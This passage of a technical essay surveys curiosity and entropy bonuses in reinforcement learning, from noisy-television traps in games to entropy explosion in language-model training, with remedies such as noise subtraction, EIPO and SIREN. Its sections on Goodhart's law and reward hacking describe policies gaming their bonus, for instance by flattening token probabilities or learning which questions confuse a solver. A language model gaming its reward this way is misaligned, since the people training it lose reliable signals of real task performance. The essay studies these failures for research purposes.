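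Later experiments also found that random network distillation draws agents to the television, though some found milder effects. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time, and the bonus was highest when it did. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a television in one room of a grid world and compared random network distillation with an agent that trains by trying to reach a goal. The random network distillation agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the television room, yet its success rate fell by only about 11%, against 8% for the goal-reaching agent. It also covered 91% of all states, against 36%, but the television had created many of those states.

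### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own agent deducts an estimate of the noise from its bonus. For each pixel, the network outputs a predicted value ŝ′ and a predicted variance σ̂², and training minimises

loss = (s′ − ŝ′)² / σ̂² + κ log σ̂²

Predicting a large variance shrinks the first term of the loss, which is divided by the variance, but increases the second. The network therefore minimizes the loss by predicting a large variance only where its errors stay large. The bonus is (s′ − ŝ′)² − λσ̂², summed over all pixels.

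Suppose the network has learned the average value of a noisy pixel and its remaining squared error averages v. The loss is then lowest at σ̂² = v/κ. If κ and λ are both 1, the deduction equals the average error, so the television gives an average reward of zero. If κ is raised to 10 and λ stays at 1, the variance estimate is only a tenth of v, and the agent still gets nine tenths of the false reward.

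The method worked in the settings where the others had failed. In Minigrid, the television barely changed how much the agent explored. In Mario and Space Invaders, the method's bonus was the only one that still worked with a television present. However, the method predicts raw pixels, which are a weak basis for curiosity. Without a television, random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features did better in both games.

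The method also depends on choosing κ well. In theory the correct value is 1, but in Minigrid, with λ = 1, an agent using that value found 85 new states without the television and 5 with it. With κ = 0.1, it found 100 and 92. The researchers attribute this to Minigrid's mostly empty observations, which make the network slow to predict any noise, so it needs a strong incentive to do so. That incentive can then make it overestimate the noise, and the researchers had to set negative bonuses to zero to compensate. Results in Mario were less sensitive to κ, but of the five settings reported, the one that got furthest without a television (κ = 10, λ = 2) got the least far with one. Tuning the agent on the ordinary game would therefore have selected the setting most vulnerable to the television.

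A harder problem is that the noise estimate is itself a prediction, and such predictions are unreliable far from the training data, where an exploring agent is supposed to go. If the network overestimates the noise in an unfamiliar room, the agent loses the bonus that should have drawn it in. If it underestimates the noise, the room attracts the agent as a noisy television would until the estimate improves. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that some randomness in the policy made up for it in practice. They don't claim that the subtraction separates the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly.

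They also found a naturally occurring trap in the Atari game Bank Heist, where a getaway car robs banks in a series of mazes. The banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, and the car can drop dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times. With inverse-dynamics features, the agent repeatedly drove in and out of the maze, dropping dynamite as it went. It stopped doing this when the researchers added noise subtraction to the same features. The game score was a misleading measure of the trapped agent's exploration. In an earlier version of the work, Mavor-Parker and colleagues reported that the score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, while the share of the maze the agent covered fell sharply.

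### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. Their example is a bet on a hidden die. You bet on six and lose. You couldn't have predicted this, but afterwards you can work out that the die must have landed on a number from one to five. If you understand the rules, that fully explains the loss, so you have nothing to learn from betting again. Another bet might teach you something if you don't understand the rules and so can't explain the result even when you know the roll.

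The agent does the same with networks. After each step, one network looks at the state s, the action a and the outcome s′ and produces a list of numbers z, which plays the part of the die roll. Another network f tries to reconstruct the outcome from s, a and z. The bonus is based on the error that remains:

bonus = w‖s′ − f(s, a, z)‖² + log [p(z | s, a) / p(z)]

where w is a weight. The second term is there to prevent cheating. Without it, z could simply be a copy of the outcome, the reconstruction would be perfect and the bonus would fall to zero before the agent had explored anything. The term is zero on average only if z is independent of the state and the action, so z can't include anything that the agent could have predicted from them. To estimate it, Jarrett and colleagues train a third network, a critic, to pick out the z that belongs to a given state and action from among z's taken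 from other steps.

This works for noise on demand because one can always describe the randomness separately from the action that reveals it, just as a die lands the same way whatever the bet. Jarrett and colleagues prove that if w is large enough, the bonus is never smaller than the KL divergence between the real distribution of outcomes and the one the agent has learned. They also prove that the bonus vanishes once the networks have learned the truth, provided they can represent it. Ordinary prediction error has the first property but not the second, since it settles at the entropy of the noise.

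In Jarrett and colleagues' maze, the version of BYOL-Explore with hindsight reached all four markers under every kind of noise, and it did as well with noise on demand as with none. Random network distillation coped with the drifting blocks but did badly with noise on demand. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no task reward, plain BYOL-Explore made no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. These are strong results, but they come from three runs per setting. The Bank Heist result is harder to interpret, because Jarrett and colleagues measured exploration by game score, which had also risen for the trapped agent in the earlier experiment. They argue that an agent has to survive to reach new cities and that survival brings points, which may be true of their agent but can't be confirmed from the score.

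The method assumes that z is big enough to hold the randomness. If it is too small, the part that doesn't fit remains as prediction error, and the television keeps producing a bonus. If it is very large, keeping it independent of the state and the action gets harder, and learning may slow down. Nobody knows the right size in advance, and Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers throughout without tuning. The independence also depends on how good the critic is. They found signs that some predictable information leaked into z in Montezuma's Revenge, where even a small leak can matter because the room number alone determines most of what is on the screen. The proof also assumes that the networks can represent the truth, which never quite holds. The leftover error does no harm if it is spread evenly, but an object that the networks can't model will keep attracting the agent even if it isn't random.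 The method also applies only to prediction-error bonuses. Counts measure how rare a state is, and ensembles measure how far their predictions differ from one another, so neither bonus contains an error in predicting the outcome that z could remove.

Neither remedy has closed the subject, and Hou and colleagues still called robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem in 2025.

### People and random pictures

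Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, used babies and scientists as models for curious machines because they lose interest both in what is predictable and in what seems likely to stay unpredictable. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether adults lose interest in the same way.

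In one experiment, people moved through a network of 61 states, most of them represented by a picture on a screen, by choosing among three buttons. A short path led to a cash prize. Partway along it, one button led to a region of 50 states where two of the three buttons jumped to another picture at random and the third led back to the path. Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had arranged the odds so that in practice each person would find the same prize every time. The value of that prize differed from person to person.

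The 57 people in the analysis learned to avoid the dead ends but spent more and more of their first search in the random region. Those whose prize was worth only 2 francs kept going back there, and their searches were no shorter in the last round than in the second. They weren't lost, since for each link on the main path, at least three quarters of participants got it right when they drew a map afterwards. A simulated agent that seeks novelty behaved much as the people did, whereas one that seeks information gain would have stopped seeking out the random region.

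The people with the 2-franc prize had a reason to look around, since they knew that better prizes existed and could have hoped to find one behind the random pictures. Those who had already found the 4-franc prize didn't have that reason, and although they spent less time in the random region, some still went there.

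## Why optimising an uncertainty reward favours degenerate outputs

Noise trapped the agents in some of these experiments and left them alone in others, sometimes with the same kind of bonus. The difference comes down to whether five premises hold:

1. The bonus rises with something other than learnable information.
2. The policy can produce that something.
3. It is easier to find than informative outputs are.
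4. The bonus for it does not fade with repetition.
5. The task reward that the agent gives up does not outweigh the bonus.

If all five are true, successful training leads to degenerate outputs, and a better optimiser only reaches them sooner. If a designer can make one of the five false, the bonus may be safe to use.

### What else raises the bonus

The entropy identity supports the first premise, because an agent that seeks predictive entropy seeks noise along with information gain. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this the regressional form of the law. Uncertainty bonuses are also vulnerable to the paper's other three forms, which are extremal, causal and adversarial.

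In the regressional form, the measured value is the true value plus independent noise. Suppose a system generates 1,000 candidate outputs whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it estimates each value with an error of standard deviation 2. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is about 3.24 × 2.24 ≈ 7.2. True value accounts for 1/(1 + 4), or a fifth, of the variance in the estimates, so the candidate with the highest estimate has a true value of about 1.4, and the other 5.8 is error. The highest true value among the candidates is about 3.2.

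In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is right on average. They illustrate this with three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates are unbiased and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

This is arguably a poor reason to fear a noisy bonus, because the winner is still worth 1.4, while a candidate picked at random is worth 0 on average. Searching harder also helps. With a million candidates, the winner's estimate rises to 10.9 and its true value to 2.2. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, calls the regressional form by far the most benign of the four for this reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends correcting the estimates with Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying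 each one by a fifth. This removes the expected gap between the winner's estimate and its true value, but the same candidate still wins.

The objection is right about normally distributed errors, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result depends on how often very large errors occur. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and selecting harder does harm. A second, independent measurement would also expose a measurement error but not the noise in an uncertainty bonus. For example, a second model that measures the entropy of a fair coin will also get 0.69 nats.

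Information gain has no noise term, so a designer who could compute it exactly could avoid rewarding noise. Nobody can do this for a large network, so designers use estimators such as ensemble disagreement, which are fitted to a limited range of data. Optimisation then moves into a region where the estimate no longer tracks information gain, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of height and basketball. Taller people tend to play better, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

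Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured this effect in language models. They sampled N answers to each question from a small Llama model, scored them with a reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks very different from the mathematics problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Normal errors can't explain these falls, because in the earlier example with such errors the true value of the winner keeps rising with the number of candidates. Yu and colleagues attribute the falls to larger samples containing more atypical answers, on which the reward model is unreliable.

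Their scorer estimated quality, but an uncertainty estimator should be more exposed to the problem because an exploration bonus is meant to send the policy to unfamiliar outputs, which a quality score does only by accident. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that the relationship between a measure and its target can break because the estimator is too simple to hold outside the range it was fitted on, or because the relationship itself changes. Both can happen with questions written for a language model. Among sensible questions, disagreement between a model's sampled answers is a fair sign of difficulty, but past a certain point it is more likely to mean that the question has no answer.

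### Manufactured randomness

An agent can't game a bonus that rises with noise if it has no way to get more noise, and this is true in many environments. A deterministic game has no randomness, so almost everything that surprises the agent is something it hasn't yet learned. This is probably why curiosity bonuses worked as well as they did in Atari games without an added source of noise, such as a television showing random images.

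This defence of bonuses works well in games but poorly in language models, where all the randomness comes from the policy. A question generator can also get noise from a second model by asking it to guess the result of a coin toss.

This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Ignorance makes outcomes unpredictable, so unpredictability is normally evidence of something to learn. But making an outcome unpredictable doesn't create anything to learn, just as practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest case metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly and changes nothing else. A policy does this when it raises its entropy bonus by flattening its own token probabilities.

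*Goodhart Taxonomy* recognises the causal form of Goodhart's law by the fact that it disappears when one chooses among existing cases by their score instead of producing cases with a high score. A method such as BALD, which picks examples from a fixed pool, can still pick noisy or unusual ones, but it can't fill the pool with noise the way a policy that writes its own examples can.

A KL penalty makes manufactured randomness more expensive, and the effect is easy to calculate for a single token. Let q be the reference model's distribution, β the weight on entropy and k the weight on the KL penalty. If no task reward is at stake, the policy p that maximises βH(p) − k KL(p ‖ q) is

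p ∝ q^(1/T), where T = 1 + β/k

T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's choices are. If the KL weight k and the entropy weight β are equal, T is 2. With k = 0.001, as in R1-Zero's training, and β = 0.01, T is 11, which makes the distribution close to uniform. The KL penalty therefore limits the randomness only if k is not small compared with β, and it restrains useful exploration by the same amount.

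The adversarial form needs a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. They write the breeder's new goal as the old goal plus the regulator's metric, the same form as a task reward plus a bonus. By this classification, any policy trained on a bonus is in the breeder's position, even if it doesn't plan, because training reinforces whatever raised the score.

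A policy that models its scorer would be harder to deal with. Even if a designer filters out gibberish, a question generator could still earn the bonus by learning which kinds of sensible-looking questions make a particular solver give inconsistent answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left this adversarial case out of its analysis because the models it tested were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Models are now much stronger, so designers can no longer rely on that assumption. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the measure secret from adversaries of ordinary intelligence, but secrecy gives little protection in reinforcement learning because every reward gives the policy information about the scorer.

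### Why noise is easy to find

Counting suggests that degenerate outputs are easier to find than informative ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible 20-token questions. Even if 100 tokens could sensibly come next at every point, only 10⁴⁰ of those questions would make sense, or about one in 10⁶².

Pretraining puts nearly all of a language model's probability on coherent text, so the model hardly ever samples a string of random tokens, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples. Starting from a pretrained model is therefore much safer than the counting argument implies, because that argument assumes a random search.

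A model rewarded for entropy can eventually reach noise by small steps. If it chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 raises it to 0.50. The same small change is available at almost every token, and each change adds to the bonus independently of the others. The bonus therefore rises gradually as the output approaches noise, whereas a right-or-wrong checker gives no reward until the whole solution is correct.

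How easy a source of reward is to find matters only because real training is imperfect. A perfect optimiser would reach the highest total reward however well hidden it was, but a real one may find the behaviour the designer wants before it finds a degenerate one. For example, an agent in a new game has plenty of unseen rooms nearby, and it may collect most of the useful part of the bonus before it finds a reliable source of noise.

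### Bonuses that fade

Many bonuses, such as those based on visit counts or ensemble disagreement, are designed to fade as the agent gathers data. If a bonus faded everywhere, noise could only delay the agent, and the argument that optimising the bonus favours degenerate outputs would fail.

Exploration bonuses that fade with repeated visits fade separately for each state. Suppose the bonus is 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state. An agent that visits one state 10,000 times earns about 199 in total, while an agent that sees 10,000 different random pictures earns 10,000, because it sees each picture for the first time. The bonus fades from one picture to the next only if the estimator treats the pictures as examples of the same thing.

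For policy entropy there is nothing to discuss. The millionth random token earns as much as the first.

### The task reward at stake

The remaining premise concerns the price of gaming. A degenerate policy is better than an honest one under the total reward if

β × (extra bonus) > task reward lost

A designer can seemingly prevent this by giving the bonus a small weight β. Say a correct answer earns 1, the bonus is the average entropy per token, and β is 0.01. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the weighted bonus can't exceed 0.12. A policy that solves a problem every time would give up 1 to gain at most 0.12 if it maximised entropy instead, so it will not switch.

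But the task reward a policy risks by producing noise depends on how good it already is. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty has only 0.05 to lose, so noise becomes the better choice, and one that has never solved the problem has nothing to lose. Designers add bonuses to help with these same problems. A smaller β does not help on an unsolved problem when GRPO's normalisation magnifies whatever reward differences remain. Sharing weights across problems may protect the policy, because randomness learned on the hard ones can reduce its reward on the easy ones.

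### Reward hacking, distraction and poor tuning

Not every failure of a bonus is reward hacking, although people often use the term for all of them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected rewards of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

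J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In one example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms, but its reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore gets more reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though its owner would prefer the other two cleaned.

Skalse and colleagues prove that reward hacking is nearly impossible to rule out. If every policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same expected reward. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If two reward functions meet neither condition, some small change of policy will raise one sum and lower the other. The problem remains even if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are allowed.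 Useful unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite.

The theorem covers fixed reward functions. A novelty bonus changes as the agent learns, but one can freeze it at any point in training and compare the total reward at that point with the task reward. The pair is hackable unless the bonus leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Almost every exploration bonus is therefore hackable, including the ones that work well. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking.

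*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more useful threshold here. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. If the base is an agent trained without a bonus, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge that kept crossing between two rooms counts as hacking, since it scored far less than the base. The maze agents distracted by a television don't meet this threshold because no agent found the goal without a bonus, so the television could slow them down but could not push them below a base of zero.

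The maze agents were distracted, spending time on noise that they could have spent on the task. Distraction can end on its own if the bonus fades, but further training will not improve a hacking policy, because it already earns a high reward under the objective it is trained on. Poor tuning is a third problem, which a different value of β would have avoided. These categories can overlap, since entropy explosion under a large β counts as both hacking and poor tuning.

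Whether any of these labels applies also depends on what one takes the true reward to be. Viteri and colleagues' toy machine has no task, so the agent that watches coloured digits is hacking only in relation to the knowledge the designer wanted. When there is a task, a policy can game the information part of its reward and still do the task well.

### Annealing

The simplest way to protect the task reward is to phase the bonus out. Policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), a method from 2022, multiplies the bonus by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches zero after C episodes. From then on, the agent trains on the task reward alone and gets no bonus for seeking out noise.

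The guarantee's value depends on what happens in the time left after the bonus ends. If the bonus ends too soon, the agent may not have found the task reward. If it ends late, the agent may have little time to unlearn its habits, and a policy that has drifted into random text might never sample a correct answer to learn from. A fixed schedule also assumes that exploration belongs at the beginning. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that across the Atari games, fading out random network distillation did better than keeping it constant. But in some games, such as Carnival, their own method increased exploration late in training, and the score jumped when it did.

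### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent toward its task, has a long history of producing unintended behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem with a simple example. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction gives an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total of 3 − 2 = 1, so an agent can collect more than 100 by repeating them and never reaching the goal.

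Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and rewards a move from s to s′ with

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, usually just below 1, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. For the cyclist, a step back now subtracts the 3 that the step forward earned, and the total reward for the round trip is −2.

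The proof is short. Over N steps, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. As N grows, γᴺ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change the state it started in, so every policy loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same. The same holds from any later state. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, an extra reward of any other form may make a bad policy optimal.

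Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this form. They reward the agent for reaching an unfamiliar state and don't penalise it for leaving. They also depend on everything the agent has seen during training, so the same move can earn a different bonus each time, whereas Φ depends only on the state. Suppose a designer turned novelty into a potential anyway, with Φ = 10 in front of a television, 0 elsewhere and γ = 0.99. The agent would gain 9.9 when it started watching, lose 0.1 for each further step of watching and lose 10 when it left. This would remove the incentive to watch television, but also the incentive to visit a new room for its novelty. A good potential is an estimate of the task reward obtainable from each state, and a designer who could make that estimate would have less need for exploration.

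*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to bonuses that depend on the agent's history. The agent receives its exploration bonuses as usual during an episode, and the last step subtracts them all, scaled up to cancel the discounting. A more general version subtracts each bonus after a chosen delay. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. In two simple environments, a grid world with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, this change kept agents from settling on bad policies and sometimes sped up learning.

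*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conversions and PIES on a harder problem, Montezuma's Revenge, and none of them did better than plain random network distillation. Subtracting the bonus later makes the expected total bonus the same whatever the agent does, so the bonus gives an agent that correctly anticipates the subtraction no reason to explore. If a language model receives the whole bonus with the last token of an answer, the subtraction happens at the same moment and cancels the bonus completely.

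Forbes and colleagues' newer method therefore lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would make an action that is suboptimal for task reward look optimal, or an optimal action look suboptimal. This improved on plain random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. But the proof uses the true value of each action, and the agent has only estimates. Before the agent has found any reward, those estimates contain very little information about which actions are worse.

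### Putting the task reward first

Chen and colleagues make the priority explicit. Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), looks for the policy with the highest total reward among those that earn as much task reward as any policy can. Since nobody knows that maximum in advance, they train a second policy on the task reward alone and use it as the standard. The exploring policy is trained on

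(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and the method adjusts α as training goes on. When the exploring policy earns less task reward than the other policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. When it earns more, α falls.

The first test of EIPO used a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor at the bottom. The agent earned a reward of 1 for every step it spent at the goal. Red dots appeared in new random places in the corridor in each episode, so they kept producing a novelty bonus. An agent trained with random network distillation spent its time on the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus, while one trained with EIPO did slightly better than the no-bonus agent.

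They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, estimating how often one beats another. Random network distillation beat training without a bonus 49% of the time, so on average the bonus did not help. EIPO beat training without a bonus 65% of the time and beat the fading bonus 59% of the time. In the games where exploration matters most, it scored about the same as the best version of random network distillation. When Chen and colleagues tuned β separately for a handful of games, a value that helped greatly in James Bond hurt performance in Yars' Revenge, and EIPO still did better than the tuned agents. These results are good evidence that much of the damage in ordinary games comes from a badly weighted bonus. The gains were less consistent when they replaced random network distillation with a prediction-error bonus.

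The constraint can't restrain an agent while neither policy has earned any task reward, because at that stage pursuing noise loses no reward. It also controls only the task reward. Among policies that do the task equally well, EIPO by design prefers the one with the largest bonus, so if a language model can reach the right answer after writing a page of random text, the bonus rewards it for writing that page.

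## Entropy bonuses in language-model training

Researchers have added a policy's entropy to its training objective since the early 1990s. In robotics and video games, this bonus is a mild and useful way to keep an agent from settling on one strategy too early. It works less well in language models, where a small weight β hardly changes the result and a slightly larger one can turn the model's answers into strings of meaningless tokens, the extreme form of entropy explosion.

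### The arithmetic of a large vocabulary

An Atari controller allows 18 actions, so the entropy of a game-playing policy is at most log 18 = 2.89 nats per step. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the family used in many of these experiments, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log 152,064 = 11.93 nats per token.

Suppose the model is certain of its next token and training moves 1% of the probability from that token evenly onto all the others. The entropy rises from zero to

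−0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log(0.01 / 152,063) ≈ 0.18 nats

If the same 1% went to a single sensible alternative, the entropy would be 0.06 nats. The bonus is therefore three times as large when that 1% is spread over the whole vocabulary.

A reasoning model may write 4,000 tokens before it answers, so a leak of 1% per token produces 40 stray tokens on average. The chance of no strays is 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5 in 10¹⁸. A game-playing agent with the same leak would also make about 40 odd moves in 4,000 steps, but each is one of 18 legal moves, and the agent can often correct it on the next step. A stray token stays in the text, and the model predicts every later token from a context that includes it.

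The bonus also grows with the length of the answer, while the reward for a correct answer is fixed. The leak adds about 700 nats over 4,000 tokens, which increases the bonus by 3.5 with β = 0.005 and by 0.7 with β = 0.001, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Averaging the entropy over the tokens doesn't change this comparison if the algorithm also averages the reward's contribution over the tokens, as the original GRPO does. The low ceiling calculated earlier, about 0.12 for β = 0.01, applies only if the entropy is averaged and the reward isn't.

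An entropy bonus can push a pretrained model toward random text even though the model rarely samples such text, because programmers usually put the entropy formula directly into the objective and differentiate it. The formula covers every token in the vocabulary, so training can raise the probability of tokens the model has never produced.

### Explosion at step 40

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems using Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation. With β = 0.005, entropy exploded at step 40, and they compared the model at that step with the original model on a question from AIME 2024.

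The original model put nearly all the probability for its first token on a few sensible words. After its entropy exploded, the distribution was almost uniform, and many of the top-ranked tokens were meaningless. In the original answer, only a small share of positions had high entropy, typically at words such as "To" and "Then" that shape the next step of the argument. In the later answer, nearly every position had high entropy, and the text was incoherent. Jiang and colleagues suspect that an odd token makes the next one harder to predict, which makes another odd token more likely. Their comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it.

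With β = 0.001, entropy did not explode, but the bonus did almost nothing to stop it from collapsing. Any useful value for this setup therefore lay in a narrow range. Jin and colleagues found a narrower range for the same model on different training data, where 0.001 eased the collapse but 0.002 made entropy rise continuously in the later stages.

### The pull of unlikely tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, attribute this sensitivity to the vocabulary's long tail of improbable tokens. If a token has probability π, the derivative of its contribution to the entropy is −(1 + log π). This is −0.3 for a token with probability one half and +12.8 for a token with probability one in a million, so the bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. At most 1/δ tokens can have a probability of δ or more. In a vocabulary of V tokens,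 at least V − 1/δ therefore fall below that threshold, and for small δ the sizes of their derivatives add up to at least

(V − 1/δ) × |1 + log δ|

For δ = 0.0001, that is 142,064 tokens and a total of about 1.2 million. In practice the tail is even longer, because on average fewer than five of Qwen2.5-7B's tokens have a probability above one in a million. The same pressure applies at every token of the answer, so Hu and colleagues conclude that it grows with both answer length and vocabulary size.

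These totals overstate how strongly the bonus pushes on a confident model, and Hu and colleagues call the measure a diagnostic. A language model gives each token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the derivative of the entropy with respect to a token's score is −π(log π + H), where π is the token's probability and H is the entropy. When π is tiny, the derivative is small even though the logarithm is large. If the tail holds a millionth of the probability, spread evenly, the combined push on its scores is about 0.00003. Once the tail holds 1%, the push is 0.16, some 6,000 times stronger. This may be why a slightly larger β makes entropy explode suddenly instead of rising slightly. The reward can't easily counteract this, because it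 can penalise only the stray tokens that the model samples, while the bonus raises the scores of all of them at once.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues supports the focus on the tail of unlikely tokens. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and tested it on AIME 2024. It scored 57.9% with no entropy bonus, 53.2% with a bonus on the whole vocabulary and 58.1% with a bonus on only the likely tokens. Excluding the tail prevented the drop, but the remaining bonus improved the score by only 0.2 points.

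The evidence on length is thinner. Their longest answers were about 8,000 tokens, and they varied the limit only for their own method, not for a plain bonus. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, reaches the same conclusion in theory. His bound on how far a policy trained with the bonus can fall short of the best one contains the term

β × L × log(V / n)

where L is the maximum length of an answer and n is, roughly, the number of optimal tokens at each step. With his own settings of β = 0.002 and L = 3,072, and only one optimal token per step, the term is about 73. A policy graded right or wrong can't lose more than 1, so the bound indicates which way the risk grows and little about its size. In a simulation with 100,000 actions, Shen found that the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal but not when only 1 or 5 were.

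### Masks and anchors

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, SIREN (selective entropy regularization), narrows the bonus in two steps and then changes what it asks for.

At each position, a top-p mask keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.8 and the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the mask keeps those two and rescales them to 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an entropy of 0.64 nats. The other 152,062 tokens don't count toward this entropy. A peak-entropy mask then keeps only the most uncertain positions in each answer, because the rest mostly fill out sentences whose direction is already set.

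The last step is an anchor. If H̄ is the average entropy at the remaining positions and H₀ was its value at the start of training, SIREN subtracts

β(H̄ − H₀)²

from the objective. The model now loses by going above H₀ as well as below it.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, SIREN averaged 46.1% on single answers, compared with 44.5% for the plain entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 and 44.2% for no bonus. With majority voting, SIREN averaged 54.6%, the plain bonus 49.2% and no bonus 48.7%. The voting gains appear largest on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where SIREN's 6.6-point lead over the best rival method amounts to only two more problems on each 30-problem exam.

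The anchor mattered far more than the masks. When Jiang and colleagues removed the anchor and kept both masks, entropy rose to an excessive level even with β = 0.0001, and the single-answer average fell to 30.6%. With the anchor but no masks, the model scored 43.6% on single answers and 52.3% with voting. Rewarding ever-higher entropy did serious damage even when the tail received no bonus, so the tail can't be the whole problem.

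Shen's method, AEnt, also uses a mask, called clamping, which ignores the least likely tokens when calculating entropy. In one experiment it dropped the bottom third of the vocabulary. Taken literally, that leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5 nats. AEnt also adjusts β during training. In that experiment, it raised β when entropy fell below 0.15 nats and lowered it when entropy passed 0.24. With clamping but a constant β, entropy still rose sharply midway through the run and the answers filled with repetitive reasoning, although the scores stayed about the same. Adjusting β prevented this.

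### Variety between answers

Even a well-controlled bonus pays for uncertainty about the next token, whereas a model that explores a problem well may be quite sure of each step while it pursues one of several approaches. Hu and colleagues designed Info-GRPO to reward that kind of variety. They add a sentence to the prompt that announces a random seed, a number from 1 to 10, and reward the model for giving answers that depend on it. The mutual information between answer and seed is

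I(answer; seed) = H(answer) − H(answer | seed)

Random tokens add equally to both entropy terms in the mutual information, so they cancel out. With ten equally likely seeds, the mutual information can't exceed log 10 = 2.30 nats, however long the answer is. A plain entropy bonus gave about 700 nats for the 1% leak.

The version that Hu and colleagues trained is less tidy. Half of the 16 answers to each problem come from the ordinary prompt and half from prompts with a seed, and the added term is

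λ × [½ H(ordinary) − H(seeded)]

with λ = 0.005. A policy that ignores the seeds now loses by adding noise. But a model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so in principle it could answer ordinary prompts randomly and seeded ones with certainty, and the limit of 2.30 nats no longer holds. When they raised the factor of ½ to 1, training became unstable and the score on AIME 2024 fell to 52.5%, below plain GRPO. They present that setting as exact mutual information, but it would be exact only if the first term came from the mixture of seeded answers.

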